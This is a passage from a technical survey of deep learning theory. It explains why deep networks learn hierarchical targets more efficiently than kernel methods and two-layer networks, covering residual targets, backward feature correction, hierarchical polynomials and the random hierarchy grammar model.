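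These results also require that only a few inputs or directions matter. When that number grows with d, finding the relevant inputs may be much easier than fitting the function on them. Abbe and colleagues give an example in which the target is the sum of a linear part, x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 + …, and a parity of many of the same inputs. The linear part reveals all the relevant inputs and their order, and the target has leap 1, but an ordinary network may still fail to fit the parity. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) finds a related problem for sums of polynomials along a growing number of directions. Each polynomial has a generative exponent of at most 2, but the number of directions alone makes the sum hard for statistical query learners.

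The staircase theorems also assume independent inputs, and so do the Gaussian results. Two papers from 2026 relax this assumption for deeper networks. Ren and colleagues allow the strongly dependent inputs that a tree-shaped grammar produces. As with the first step of a staircase, the label must still correlate with the lower-level parts of the target before the network has learned anything else. Daniely allows any input distribution but supplies labels for the intermediate steps. Both proofs assume the layers are trained one at a time, although the staircase simulations succeeded with all layers trained together.

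## Compositions of two functions: what three-layer networks learn

The simplest deep target is a composition of two functions, g(p(x)). The inner function p reduces the input to one or a few numbers, called features, and the outer function g turns these into the label. Once a network has learned p, it only has to fit g, which has far fewer inputs than the full target. But the training examples contain only x and the label, so the network has to learn p without being given its values.

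### A main signal and a small correction

On CIFAR-10, kernel methods reached 77% to 85% accuracy in 2019, against 96% for ResNet, a deep network with shortcut connections that add a layer's input to its output. To explain such gaps, Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, studied targets of the form

H(x) = F(x) + α·G(F(x)),

where F and G are smooth two-layer networks and α is a small number. By analogy, F might account for the images that kernel methods classify correctly, and the correction αG(F) for the extra 11% that only ResNet gets right.

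Their three-layer residual network computes u(x) + v(u(x)), where the first hidden layer produces u and the second produces v. SGD trains both hidden layers at once, while the output weights keep their random starting values. F is the larger and simpler part of the target, so u approaches it first. After that, v only has to learn a function of F's few outputs, which takes much less data than learning a function of all d inputs.

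The network reaches a squared error of about α⁴. A learner that fitted F perfectly and ignored G would have an error of about α², so the network must also have learned most of the correction αG(F). The remaining error arises because the first layer cannot fully separate F from αG(F), so its output u is off by about α. Computing G from u then changes αG by about α × α = α², and squaring gives α⁴.

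This works only if the layers train together, so that the second layer can compensate for the first layer's error of size α. If the first layer were trained alone and then frozen, the second would receive only F plus an error of size α, and Allen-Zhu and Li argue that it might then be impossible to correct the error. In a follow-up paper, they showed that with enough data, joint training can also correct the first layer, which removes the α⁴ floor.

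The proof starts much like a proof about lazy training, by showing that some good setting of the weights lies close to the random start. Whenever the error is well above α⁴, a gradient step on average brings the weights closer to that setting, so the error cannot stay high for long. Unlike in lazy training, the second layer's features are not fixed in advance, because its input, u, changes as the first layer learns.

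The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, after suitable scaling. The number of examples needed grows as one over the square of the permitted error and otherwise depends only on the size and smoothness of F, not on how complicated G(F(x)) is as a function of the original inputs.

That complexity does matter for kernel methods. In Allen-Zhu and Li's hard case, the inputs are random signs and k of them are relevant. The target function has k outputs, each equal to one of the relevant inputs plus α times the product of all k. If the number of examples is less than a thousandth of the number of possible sets of k inputs, any kernel method has an error above α²/16 on at least 99% of these targets. This follows from the same dimension-counting argument as Hsu's bound. If α = d^(−0.1) and k is fixed, the residual network reaches an error of α^3.9 from about d^1.8 examples, while kernel methods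 stay above α²/16 even with d^(0.9k) examples.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the idea on 30 random signs. F consisted of the 15 products x1x2, x3x4, …, x29x30, and each coordinate of G was plus or minus the product of F's first four outputs. With α = 0.3, a network that learns F but ignores G has a total error of 15 × 0.3² = 1.35. They trained on 500 examples when adjusting all layers and 1,000 when adjusting only the hidden ones. The three-layer residual network was the only method to get clearly below 1.35. Two kernel methods failed at every width that fitted in the GPU's memory, and so did ordinary networks with two and three layers.

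A second experiment varied the strength of the main signal, using the target βF + 0.3·G(F). The network failed to learn the correction when β was below about 0.3. Failure at β = 0 is expected from the results on parities, because the target is then just the parity of eight inputs, up to a sign. The main signal has the same role as the early terms of a staircase.

They also tested a different explanation for why networks do well on new inputs, which is that SGD finds the network with the smallest weights. The target was a product of six inputs. A two-layer network built by hand had moderate weights and an error of about 0.01, and a network with weights that small only needs to fit a number of examples proportional to d to do well on new inputs. Always guessing zero gives an error of 1. With 40 inputs and 5,000 examples, SGD never got the test error below 0.69 at any width from 200 to 100,000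 neurons, so it did not find the small-weight solution, at least on this target.

### Targets that depend only on distance

These theorems separate residual networks from kernel methods, but not three-layer networks from two-layer ones. The hard case resembles x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1x2x3x4, which has the merged-staircase property, so a two-layer network may also be able to learn it. To prove that the extra layer helps training, we need a target that gradient descent can learn with three layers but that no two-layer network of reasonable size can represent.

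In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, Safran and Lee (2021) gave what was, to their knowledge, the first such example. Their target is the indicator function of a ball, which is 1 if the input lies within a distance λ of the origin and 0 otherwise, for some λ between 1 and 2. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth, step-shaped activation, and an output neuron that clips the weighted sum to between 0 and 1. The clipping counts as the extra nonlinear layer, although no weights come after it.

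The hidden weights stay at their random initial values, and gradient descent trains only the output neuron. The random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so an average over many hidden neurons depends only on the input's distance from the origin. Except near the boundary and very far away, the right output weights make the sum greater than 1 inside the ball and less than 0 outside it, so clipping it to between 0 and 1 gives exactly the right label. Clipping also makes the training problem nonconvex, possibly with exponentially many poor local minima, but Safran and Lee show that good weights exist close to the initial ones and that the gradient points towards them.

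The guarantee is polynomial, but it requires at least 12,000⁴ neurons, or about 2 × 10^16, and more than 10^52 examples. The number of examples also grows as the fifteenth power of one over the permitted error. Safran and Lee did not try to reduce the constants.

They prove two lower bounds for two-layer networks, using a different input distribution for each. In the first, some inputs are extremely far from the origin, and a two-layer network needs exponential width to get the squared error below a constant times 1/d⁴, however it is trained. The bound follows from Eldan and Shamir's lower bound for a function that is a sum of about d² thin shells. Each shell is the difference between two balls, so if two-layer networks could approximate every ball, they could approximate that function too. At d = 100, 1/d⁴ is 10^(−8), and a two-layer network with a slightly larger error would be good enough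 for many uses.

In the second distribution, each input is the sum of two random unit vectors. The lower bound now covers larger errors, but only for gradient descent with standard settings. The time needed to reach error ε grows roughly exponentially in the smaller of d and 1/√ε. For a fixed error, this bound is only polynomial in d.

The third layer also helps at ordinary accuracies. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016), Safran and Shamir trained ReLU networks on the indicator function of a ball. A three-layer network with hidden layers of 100 and 20 neurons did significantly better than two-layer networks with 100, 200, 400 and 800 neurons. The widest two-layer network had about 80,000 parameters, several times as many as the three-layer network, and each doubling of the width helped less than the one before.

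Safran and Lee's hidden layer stays fixed during training, so their result shows a benefit of depth without any feature learning. Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, trained both layers. Their target is ReLU(1 − ‖x‖), a cone that has height 1 at the origin and falls to zero at distance 1, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. In their network, the second hidden layer computes the output using only a single number, u(x), which it receives from the first.

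This network is simple to analyse because the inputs and the target are rotationally symmetric. If the first layer is infinitely wide and its weights start out spread equally over all directions, they stay that way throughout training, so u(x) is always an exact multiple of ‖x‖. Training only has to adjust this multiple and the second layer, which behaves like a single neuron.

A finite network breaks the symmetry slightly, and the deviation could grow exponentially during training. To control it, Ren, Zhou and Ge split the error approximately into the error that would remain if u were an exact multiple of ‖x‖ and a term that measures how far u is from such a multiple. The gradients of the two parts barely interfere, so training reduces both together. With polynomial width in the first layer and constant width in the second, the error falls below any chosen level in polynomial time.

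The theorem uses exact averages over the input distribution, so it does not establish how many examples are enough. It also uses a continuous-time version of gradient descent that clips large gradients, because the inputs are so spread out that the gradient would otherwise be undefined. Ren, Zhou and Ge chose this distribution to match the known lower bound for two-layer networks. That bound applies only to errors below about 1/d⁶, or 10^(−12) at d = 100.

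### Polynomials of a hidden feature

In both of these results the hidden feature is the distance from the origin, which a layer of random neurons already computes on average. A quadratic feature x′Ax with an unknown matrix A is harder, because training has to find about d²/2 unknown entries. Nichani, Damian and Lee proved in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that three-layer networks can learn targets of the form g(x′Ax), where g is a polynomial of degree q. The first layer keeps its random weights. A single gradient step on the second layer extracts the feature, and the output layer then fits g.

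This takes about d⁴ examples, while kernel methods need about d^(2q), because the target has degree 2q in the inputs. For a cubic g and 100 inputs, ignoring constants, this means 10^8 examples, compared with 10^12 for kernel methods. They also proved a separation between three-layer and two-layer networks, using the target ReLU(x′Ax) for a suitable matrix A.

Unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's target, g(x′Ax) has no separate term that reveals the feature. But g itself usually contains one. Suppose g(z) = z³, and write p for the feature x′Ax, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If p adds up small contributions from many directions, it is approximately Gaussian. We can then write

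p³ = 3p + (p³ − 3p).

The first part is quadratic in the inputs. The second is the third Hermite polynomial of p, which is almost uncorrelated with every quadratic function of the inputs. When the number of examples is limited, random features can fit only quadratic functions, so fitting them to the target gives something close to 3p, which is the hidden feature up to a constant. This limitation is a weakness when random features are used to learn the whole target, but here it helps by filtering out everything except the feature.

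*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Nichani and Lee, 2023) extended the method to features of any fixed degree k, with Gaussian inputs. The network passes a single number from its lower part to its upper part, with a shortcut to the output. Gradient descent first trains the weights that produce this number, then trains the weights of the outer function on fresh examples. All other weights stay fixed.

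The network needs about d^k examples, the same as for learning the feature directly, while kernel methods need about d^(kq). For quadratic features, taking many gradient steps instead of one reduces the number of examples needed from d⁴ to d². No method can do fundamentally better, because A has on the order of d² unknown entries.

For k of 2 or more, the theorem requires p to be a sum of about d terms of similar size, each depending on its own small set of directions. An example is the sum

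x1x2x3 + x4x5x6 + x7x8x9 + …,

scaled to have variance 1. With 100 inputs (or 99, to be exact) and a cubic g, the three-layer network needs about 10^6 examples and kernel methods need about 10^18. Earlier guarantees for two-layer networks do not cover this target, because they require it to depend on only a few directions. That does not prove that two-layer networks fail.

The outer function also needs a linear part, that is, an information exponent of 1. For g(z) = z² − 1, the quadratic part of the target is close to zero, so the first stage would find nothing.

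### Several features at once

When the target depends on several quadratic features, the linear part of g is one particular combination of them. If this part dominates, every neuron in the second layer learns that same combination. Fu, Nichani and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks*, therefore assume that the linear part is nearly zero, the opposite of what the earlier papers assume. They also require the second-order part of g to depend on all r features to a similar degree. A typical target is the sum of the squares of r features, minus its mean.

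Their second layer uses an activation equal to t² near zero, whose slope is 2t. The gradient for a neuron therefore depends on its current weights, and neurons with different random starting weights move towards different combinations of the features. If the weights started at zero, as in the earlier work, the gradient would vanish. After one step, the neurons together represent all r features, and a linear transformation recovers them.

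The first stage needs about d⁴ examples. The second stage, fitting g, needs a number of examples that grows as a power of r but does not depend on d. A new task that uses the same features with a different outer function requires repeating only the second stage. The table compares these results, omitting constants and logarithms, where q is the degree of the outer function.

| Hidden features | Training of the feature layer | Examples, three-layer network | Examples, kernel methods |
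|---|---|---|---|
| One quadratic | One gradient step | d⁴ | d^(2q) |
| One quadratic | Many gradient steps | d² | d^(2q) |
| One polynomial of degree k | Many gradient steps | d^k | d^(kq) |
| r quadratics | One gradient step | d⁴, plus a power of r | d^(2q) |

All the results in the table assume Gaussian inputs or inputs spread evenly over a sphere. In every case the first layer stays random, so these three-layer networks learn only one level of features.

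### Reducing the dimension layer by layer

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, analysed networks that train the first layer too. Their simplest targets, which they call single-index Gaussian hierarchical targets, have two levels of features. The first level consists of d^ε unknown directions in the input, where ε is between 0 and 1. The second level is a single number h, and the label is a function of h:

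z = W\*x, h = a·P(z)/√(d^ε), y = g(h).

Here the rows of W\* are the unknown directions, which are orthogonal to one another. P is a degree-k polynomial applied to each entry of z, and a is a list of weights. The inputs are Gaussian. In a multi-index target, the label depends on several numbers like h.

Each layer can reduce the dimension of the problem for the next. The first layer finds the directions in W\*, which takes about d^(1+ε) examples because W\* has that many entries. The rest of the target is then a function of only d^ε variables. The second layer finds h, a polynomial of degree k in those variables, from about d^(kε) examples. The last layer fits a function of one variable, which takes very few examples.

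The main example is y = tanh(h) with ε = 1/2, where P is the sum of the second and third Hermite polynomials. With d = 10,000 inputs, the first layer reduces the problem to 100 variables, and the second reduces it to one. Both steps take about d^1.5 examples, or one million.

In the same case, kernel methods need about d² (100 million) training examples to beat guessing and d³ (a trillion) to learn the cubic part. A two-layer network can find the 100 directions from a million examples, but it then has to fit the whole target as a polynomial in those directions. A million examples are enough for degree three. The next useful terms have degree six, and learning them takes about 100^6 (a trillion) examples. The figures for two-layer networks come from a heuristic count of parameters, and Dandi, Pesce and colleagues did not prove that such networks can do no better.

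They did prove the result for three-layer networks and single-index targets, using a modified training procedure:

1. The first layer trains for a small number of steps, each on a fresh batch of about d^(1+ε) examples. After every step, each neuron's weights are scaled back to length 1. During this stage the second layer is the identity matrix, which passes the first layer's outputs on unchanged.
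2. The second layer is reset and takes one large step on a fresh batch of about d^(kε) examples, with a preconditioned gradient.
3. The output layer is fitted by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the first layer's outputs. An ordinary gradient step favours the low-degree parts of the target, because those outputs respond to them most strongly. Preconditioning removes this imbalance, so one step gives roughly the same result as a full regression. Without it, the second layer would need about d^(2kε) examples. In the tanh example, that raises the requirement from a million to a trillion and removes the advantage over kernel methods. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues point out that common optimizers such as Adam also precondition the gradient, although Adam rescales each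 weight separately instead of using the full covariance matrix.

The proof also restricts the target. All the weights in a must be equal, g must have information exponent 1, P must have information exponent 2, and g must have no correlation with the Hermite polynomials of degree 2 to k. The last condition excludes the tanh example, because tanh(z) correlates with z³ − 3z. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues regard this condition as a technicality that a longer proof could remove.

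Their simulations of a similar target, which used ordinary small-batch gradient descent without the resets or rescaling, support this view. Three-layer networks trained one layer at a time began to learn at about d^1.5 examples, and with more data their error fell below the theoretical best for a two-layer network at that stage. Training all the layers jointly gave similar results. In both cases, the first layer began to line up with W\*, and the second with h, at around d^1.5 examples. The change was gradual, as expected with a moderate number of inputs.

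The same count of parameters suggests how many examples a function with more levels should need. Suppose that d = 10,000 inputs reduce to 100 directions, then to 10 features that each depend on a separate block of 10 directions, and finally to one number, with cubic polynomials at both later levels. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues estimate that learning the directions takes d^1.5, or a million, examples, learning the ten features takes d^1.75, or 10 million, and learning the final number takes d^0.75, or a thousand, for a total of about 10 million.

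For these deeper targets, they proved only parts of the argument. They showed that the first layer can still find the relevant directions when the target is a two-level multi-index function. They also proved that, at any depth, one preconditioned step can find the single feature at the top, but only if the layers below have already recovered their features perfectly. A complete proof would have to show that a middle layer can find many features at once, with errors small enough for the next layer to succeed.

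## Stacks of quadratic functions and joint training

To learn a target with many levels of features, a network has to keep the errors in one layer from ruining the next. In *Backward Feature Correction* (2020, final version published at a learning theory conference in 2023), Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a variant of SGD can do this for stacks of quadratic functions, even when the number of layers grows with the input size d. All the layers keep training together, and the features in the lower layers improve as the higher layers do, so the lower layers don't have to be accurate before the higher ones start training.

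In Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier result on residual networks, the target was F + α·G(F), so the labels gave every output of F, the hidden features, with an error of only about α. A kernel method could match that result in two rounds, by first learning an approximation to F and then using it as an extra input when learning G. The stacked targets output a single number, which does not reveal the individual features in this way, and Allen-Zhu and Li know of no comparable shortcut.

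### The family of targets

The first layer of the target contains the squares of the inputs, shifted to have mean zero. Each neuron in the second layer takes a weighted sum of these and squares it. From the third layer on, each neuron squares a weighted sum that combines the layer below with at least one layer further down. The connections to layers further down are skip links, like the shortcuts in ResNet. If S_ℓ(x) is the sum of all the outputs of layer ℓ, the target is

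S_2(x) + α_3·S_3(x) + … + α_L·S_L(x).

Each layer doubles the degree, so the target is a polynomial of degree 2^L. With L = 4 the degree is 16, and three of the layers have weights to learn. A polynomial of degree 16 in a million variables has about 5 × 10^82 coefficients on its highest-degree terms, far too many to fit directly. A quadratic function of a million variables has about 5 × 10^11, which is still a huge number but grows only as the square of the number of variables. The hope is to learn the target as a sequence of quadratic functions, each applied to features the network has already learned.

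The theorem covers only targets whose layers narrow quickly, with a width of roughly d^(1/2^ℓ) at layer ℓ. For an input dimension d of one million, this gives about 32 neurons in layer 2, six in layer 3 and two in layer 4. The target's weight matrices must not stretch or shrink any direction too much, and the inputs have to be Gaussian or come from certain mixtures of Gaussians.

The most important condition is the information gap, which requires each α to be much smaller than the one before, by a factor that grows as a small power of d, so each higher layer contributes less to the output. The higher layers still matter. If the gaps are no larger than the theorem requires, α_L is at least 1/√d, or 0.001 when d is a million, and a network that left out the top layer could not reach an error much smaller than that.

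### Forward feature learning

Allen-Zhu and Li explain the learning process with the target

x1^4 + 2x2^4 + 0.1·(x1^4 + 2x2^4 + x3²)².

Ideally, the network's lower layer learns x1^4 + 2x2^4, which is a quadratic function of the squared inputs. The upper layer can then fit the rest as a quadratic function of that result and x3², without searching through all polynomials of degree eight. Allen-Zhu and Li call this forward feature learning.

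However, the lower layer trains on the whole target, and x1^4 + 2x2^4 is usually not the best fit of degree four. Multiplying out the last term gives, among other things, 0.1·x3^4 and 0.2·x1^4·x3². The lower layer can represent the first of these exactly. It can partly imitate the second with a multiple of x1²·x3², because x1^4 and x1² are correlated. It might therefore learn something like

(x1² + 0.32·x3²)² + 2x2^4.

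With Gaussian inputs, this predicts the label better than x1^4 + 2x2^4 does, but it is a worse feature because the upper layer needs x1^4 and instead receives a mixture of x1^4 and terms in x3. If the lower layer's weights are frozen at this point, the mixture stays, and the error can spread to every layer above.

### Backward feature correction

Now suppose both layers train together. The lower layer's features are slightly wrong, but close enough for the upper layer to fit most of the term 0.1·(x1^4 + 2x2^4 + x3²)². This leaves the lower layer with a target much closer to x1^4 + 2x2^4. Imitating the terms in x3 no longer reduces the error, so training removes most of x3 from the lower layer, a process called backward feature correction.

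A second example shows how the errors shrink. Take the target

x1^4 + x2^4 + α·[(x1^4 + x3)² + (x2^4 + x4)²],

and suppose the lower layer at first learns x1² + α·x3² where it should learn x1², an error of size α. The upper layer builds on this feature, so its own features are also off by about α. But their contribution to the output carries a factor of α, so the output is off by only about α². That is all the lower layer can still wrongly absorb, and its error falls to about α². The same reasoning then gives α³, and so on. With α = 0.1, the errors are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, with no lower limit. In actual training there are no separate rounds, because every step of SGD adjusts both layers.

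The proof needs an information gap because each correction multiplies the error by α, and the errors would not shrink if α were close to 1.

A lower layer can also fit its part of the target perfectly and still learn useless features. For example,

(x1² + 2x2²)²/5 + (2x1² − x2²)²/5 = x1^4 + x2^4.

Two neurons that compute the terms on the left give the correct sum. But the next layer cannot then compute (x1^4 + x3)² + (x2^4 + x4)², because no quadratic function of x3, x4 and the two neurons' outputs equals it.

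The solution is to use more neurons than the target has and initialize them randomly. Each neuron then learns a different random mixture, (a·x1² + b·x2²)². Each mixture is a combination of x1^4, x1²·x2² and x2^4, so three mixtures are normally enough for the next layer to recover x1^4 and x2^4 separately. Extra neurons make a layer easier to train in most proofs, and here they also give the next layer a richer set of features.

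### What the theorem guarantees

If L grows more slowly than log log d and the target meets the conditions, then with probability at least 99%, Allen-Zhu and Li's algorithm reaches any chosen error using data and time polynomial in d and one over the error. For a squared error of ε², the detailed version of the theorem requires about d² + d/ε^6 examples, times factors that depend on the target's widths and degree. The guarantee also covers labels that no target in the family fits perfectly. The network's error then comes close to that of the best target.

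A second theorem bounds the error in the learned features. Suppose the first ℓ layers have trained as far as they can without the layers above. Up to a rotation, the features in a trained layer j then have a squared error of at most about (α_(ℓ+1)/α_j)². For example, let α_2, α_3 and α_4 be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. While layer 2 trains alone, the squared error of its features is around 0.01. It falls to around 0.0001 after layer 3 joins, and after layer 4 joins it keeps falling along with the training error.

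This result concerns the path that training takes. Other networks might have an equally small error but very different features, so the proof follows the weights from the start of training and shows that SGD does not reach those networks.

The permitted depth L grows extremely slowly with the number of inputs d. For d = one million, the base-2 logarithm of d is 19.9, and the logarithm of that is 4.3. Squaring d adds one to this double logarithm, so a trillion inputs give 5.3, and reaching 10 would take about 10^308 inputs. L has to grow more slowly than the double logarithm. Since this is a condition on growth, it does not give a definite number of layers for any particular d.

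The limit exists because repeated squaring produces very large numbers. If every layer's weights can double the size of a signal, the output can be of order 2^(2^L), which is 65,536 for L = 4 and about 2 × 10^19 for L = 6. The algorithm's running time depends on the size of the output, so the output has to stay polynomial in d.

The widths in the theorem are also much smaller than the rough figure of d^(1/2^ℓ) suggests. Even with the smallest constants the simplified version allows, layer 2 can have at most d^(1/81) neurons, which means one neuron for a million inputs. A second neuron would require about 2 × 10^24 inputs. The more general version allows wider layers, but only with a larger information gap. The theorem is therefore evidence that the mechanism can work at growing depth, but its guarantee does not cover networks of a practical size.

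### How the algorithm differs from ordinary SGD

Most of the algorithm's updates are ordinary SGD steps, but Allen-Zhu and Li made several changes to simplify the proof. Training starts with the lowest layer, and each higher layer joins when the error falls below a set threshold. The earlier layers keep training throughout, unlike in layerwise training. Small random noise in each step helps the weights leave saddle points.

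Each layer also has two sets of weights. A large set makes training easier, and a smaller set, with as many neurons as the target has, produces the features for the layers above. A penalty keeps the two sets consistent. The smaller set is necessary because the error determines only products of the large weights. If the products are off by 0.0001, the weights can be off by as much as the square root, 0.01. When a small set is first added to the training, a standard matrix factorisation gives it a starting value, and SGD updates it from then on.

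During training, the squaring function levels off for large values. Polynomials of high degree take enormous values on rare inputs, so without this cap, proving that good performance on the training set carries over to new inputs would require about d^(2^L) examples.

Finally, training the network requires the target's pattern of skip links and the approximate values of the α's. The algorithm can find these by trying all the possibilities, which takes polynomial time because there are so few layers. The proof cannot do without the skip links, because different features can produce the same polynomial (x1x2 times x3x4 is also x1x3 times x2x4), and the terms that a skip link adds help determine which features are right.

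In experiments on image data, adding layers in stages gave almost the same accuracy as training all of them from the start. The experiments did not test the two sets of weights or the matrix factorisation, and the theorem still applies only to the full procedure.

### What other methods need

A kernel method has to fit the whole polynomial at once. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this requires d^(Ω(2^L)) examples, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to 2^L. Their proof applies the dimension count from their earlier paper to Gaussian inputs. The hard targets have one neuron per layer, and the second layer depends on an unknown set of 2^(L−1) inputs. For L = 4 and a million inputs, there are about 2.5 × 10^43 such sets. With fewer examples than a thousandth of the number of sets, a kernel method fails to learn the top layer's contribution to at least 99% of these targets.

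As stated, the bound applies only when L is at most a hundredth of log log d. Even for L = 3, d would need more than 10^89 digits. This restriction on L probably comes from the proof, since the same kind of dimension count gives bounds for parities at ordinary sizes.

A similar bound of d^(Ω(2^L)) holds for the number of neurons in a two-layer network, but only if the activation is a polynomial of degree at most 2^L. The bound does not cover ReLU neurons, so it does not show that ordinary two-layer networks fail on these targets.

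The harder comparison is with methods that also learn in stages, such as a kernel method applied several times, with each round's output used as the next round's input. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a fixed number of rounds is not enough, because after a few rounds the features can still number as many as a fixed power of d, and the rest of the target is a polynomial of high degree in those features. If the number of rounds grows, the procedure resembles layerwise training, and the errors in the early features remain. Adding a correction step may not fix them, because a small error in the output guarantees accurate features only if the weights follow the path that SGD takes.

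These arguments are plausible, but they do not prove that layerwise methods fail, and someone may yet find a simple layerwise algorithm for the whole family. The arguments also concern targets with wide layers, whereas the proved lower bound for kernel methods uses targets with one neuron per layer.

### Layerwise and joint training on images

The clearest evidence for backward feature correction comes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Allen-Zhu and Li first trained only the lowest layers of a 34-layer residual network, then froze some or all of those layers and trained the rest. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

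| Layers trained first | Those layers alone | All of them frozen, rest trained | Last 4 unfrozen | Last 8 unfrozen | All layers trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 67.3% | 69.8% | 76.2% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| 11 | 68.0% | 69.9% | 74.8% | 78.4% | 79.4% |
| 15 | 74.8% | 74.2% | 77.3% | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| 21 | 76.9% | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.1% |

Training the rest of the network on top of 11 frozen layers raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, while training all the layers together raised it by 11.4. Unfreezing four of the frozen layers recovered about half of the difference and unfreezing eight recovered most of it, so the correction to earlier layers reaches at least eight layers down.

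They also compared strict layerwise training with joint training on this type of network and on VGG-19, an older design without shortcuts. In the layerwise runs, they trained each new layer together with a temporary output layer, then froze it. The joint runs were the same but without freezing. Layerwise training was already worse at the second hidden layer. In networks of moderate width, its accuracy stopped improving after about three layers, while the accuracy of joint training kept improving with depth.

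In a smaller test on the five-layer network AlexNet, training the first layer alone eventually stopped changing its features. The features started to improve again when the other layers joined the training.

These results show that lower layers need further training once higher layers are present, but not why. Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that a layer trained alone overfits to patterns too complex for it. A layer trained alone to classify images may also discard details that later layers need, which would lower accuracy in much the same way.

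The theory also predicts that the corrections are small. In the experiment with 34 layers, the weights of the lower layers before and after joint training had an average correlation between 0.93 and 0.97. However, a penalty in the joint runs kept those weights close to their earlier values. Accuracy did not suffer, so good features exist near the ones that the lower layers learn alone. But the experiment does not show that the weights would stay as close without the penalty.

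### Evidence for the information gap

If a yes-or-no label is the sign of the stacked target plus one independent Gaussian input, then α_ℓ is approximately the share of labels that change when layer ℓ is included. The information gap then means that examples requiring more layers are rarer. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that their algorithm also learns such labels.

To test whether real images follow this pattern, they trained a wide residual network at 16 different depths. A network with two hidden layers classified more than 75% of CIFAR-10 correctly, and increasing the depth from seven to eight added less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, a network with three hidden layers ranked the correct class among its top ten for 86.64% of images. These diminishing returns fit the assumption, but they do not show that the labels are a sum of separate contributions or that the gap is as large as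 the theorem requires.

The evidence that training fails without the gap comes from the earlier experiment on βF + 0.3·G(F), where the network stopped learning the correction once it was stronger than the main signal. That experiment used parities, so the failure may be specific to parity-like targets. For example, three-layer networks can learn the cube of a quadratic feature without a separate main signal.

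### Quadratic and ReLU networks

Practical networks rarely square their inputs, so Allen-Zhu and Li tested how much accuracy networks lose when squaring replaces ReLU. They report the best of ten runs for each network.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Training time in GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, 22 layers | 96.59% | 81.43% | 3 |
| Quadratic network, 22 layers | 95.08% | 75.65% | 3.5 |
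| Best kernel method in the comparison | 89.8% | 68.2% | About 1,000 |

The quadratic network clearly outperforms the kernel method on both datasets. It is close to the ReLU network on CIFAR-10 but almost six percentage points behind on CIFAR-100. Its activation was z + 0.1z² rather than the theorem's pure square, because the linear term made training more stable. The comparison shows that networks with quadratic terms can learn to classify real images well, but it does not connect the theorem directly to ReLU networks.

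### Later work on deeper targets

Ren and colleagues say the 2020 algorithm is highly specialised because the lower layers overfit. If the lower layers receive a clean signal from the label and do not overfit, training one layer at a time can be enough, and the proof can treat each layer separately. They add that limiting what a single layer can fit can sometimes prevent the overfitting.

Daniely's theorem also changes the problem, by assuming that training includes labels for intermediate steps. The partial proof by Dandi, Pesce and colleagues is for different targets, namely deeper Gaussian hierarchies. None of these results gives a simpler algorithm for the stacked quadratic family.

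## Grammar trees learned one layer at a time

Layerwise training provably works on a family of deep targets generated by an artificial grammar called the random hierarchy model. On stacked quadratic targets, by contrast, it can leave errors in the lower layers that later training doesn't correct. The grammar expands a label through several levels of hidden symbols into an input string. The training data contain only the strings and their labels, so the network has to infer the hidden symbols from these.

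### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model as a simplified version of data made of nested parts. For example, a photograph may contain a face, which contains eyes, which consist of edges.

The grammar has L levels. Each label has m rules, and each rule replaces the label with s symbols. Each symbol in turn has m rules, each of which replaces it with s symbols from the next level's alphabet. After L levels, the string has d = s^L symbols and is the network's input. The rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. Each training example starts from a random label and expands each symbol with one of its m rules, chosen at random. The rules are unambiguous, meaning that no two symbols at the same level can produce the same group of s symbols, so anyone who knew the rules could work back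 from a string to its label.

Here is a small grammar with L = 2, s = 2 and m = 2. The labels are A and B, the hidden symbols are p, q and r, and the input letters are a, b and c.

- A becomes pr or qp
- B becomes qr or rq
- p becomes ab or ca
- q becomes bb or ac
- r becomes cc or ba

Suppose we start from A and randomly choose qp for A, ac for q and ab for p. The resulting string is acab. Each string involves three expansions with two options each, so each label produces 2^3 = 8 strings. Together the two labels produce 16 of the 81 possible four-letter strings.

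A label produces m^((d−1)/(s−1)) strings, because (d−1)/(s−1) symbols have to be expanded and each has m possible rules. With pairs (s = 2), four levels (d = 16) and eight rules per symbol (m = 8), each label produces 8^15, or about 35 trillion, strings.

Most of the learnable targets in earlier sections are smooth or depend on a few inputs or directions. Here, however, the label depends on every position in the string, and changing a single letter can change it. For example, in the small grammar, abba has label A and bbba has label B.

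### Synonyms

A patch is a group of s neighbouring symbols that come from the same symbol one level up. Cagnetta and colleagues call two patches synonyms if the same hidden symbol can produce both, like ab and ca in the example. A learner that recognises synonyms could replace each patch with a single symbol, making the string s times shorter. Repeating this L times would reduce the string to its label.

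The hidden symbols never appear in the data, but their correlation with the label reveals them. Once the hidden symbol is fixed, its synonym is chosen at random, regardless of the label. Synonyms in the same position therefore occur equally often with any given label. In the small grammar, with both labels equally likely, the first pair of letters has the following probabilities.

| First pair | Hidden symbol | Probability that the label is A |
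|---|---|---|
| ab or ca | p | 1 |
| bb or ac | q | 1/2 |
| cc or ba | r | 0 |

Counting labels is enough to sort the six pairs into the right three groups. The learner can then rewrite acab as qp, and a second round of counting shows that qp always has label A.

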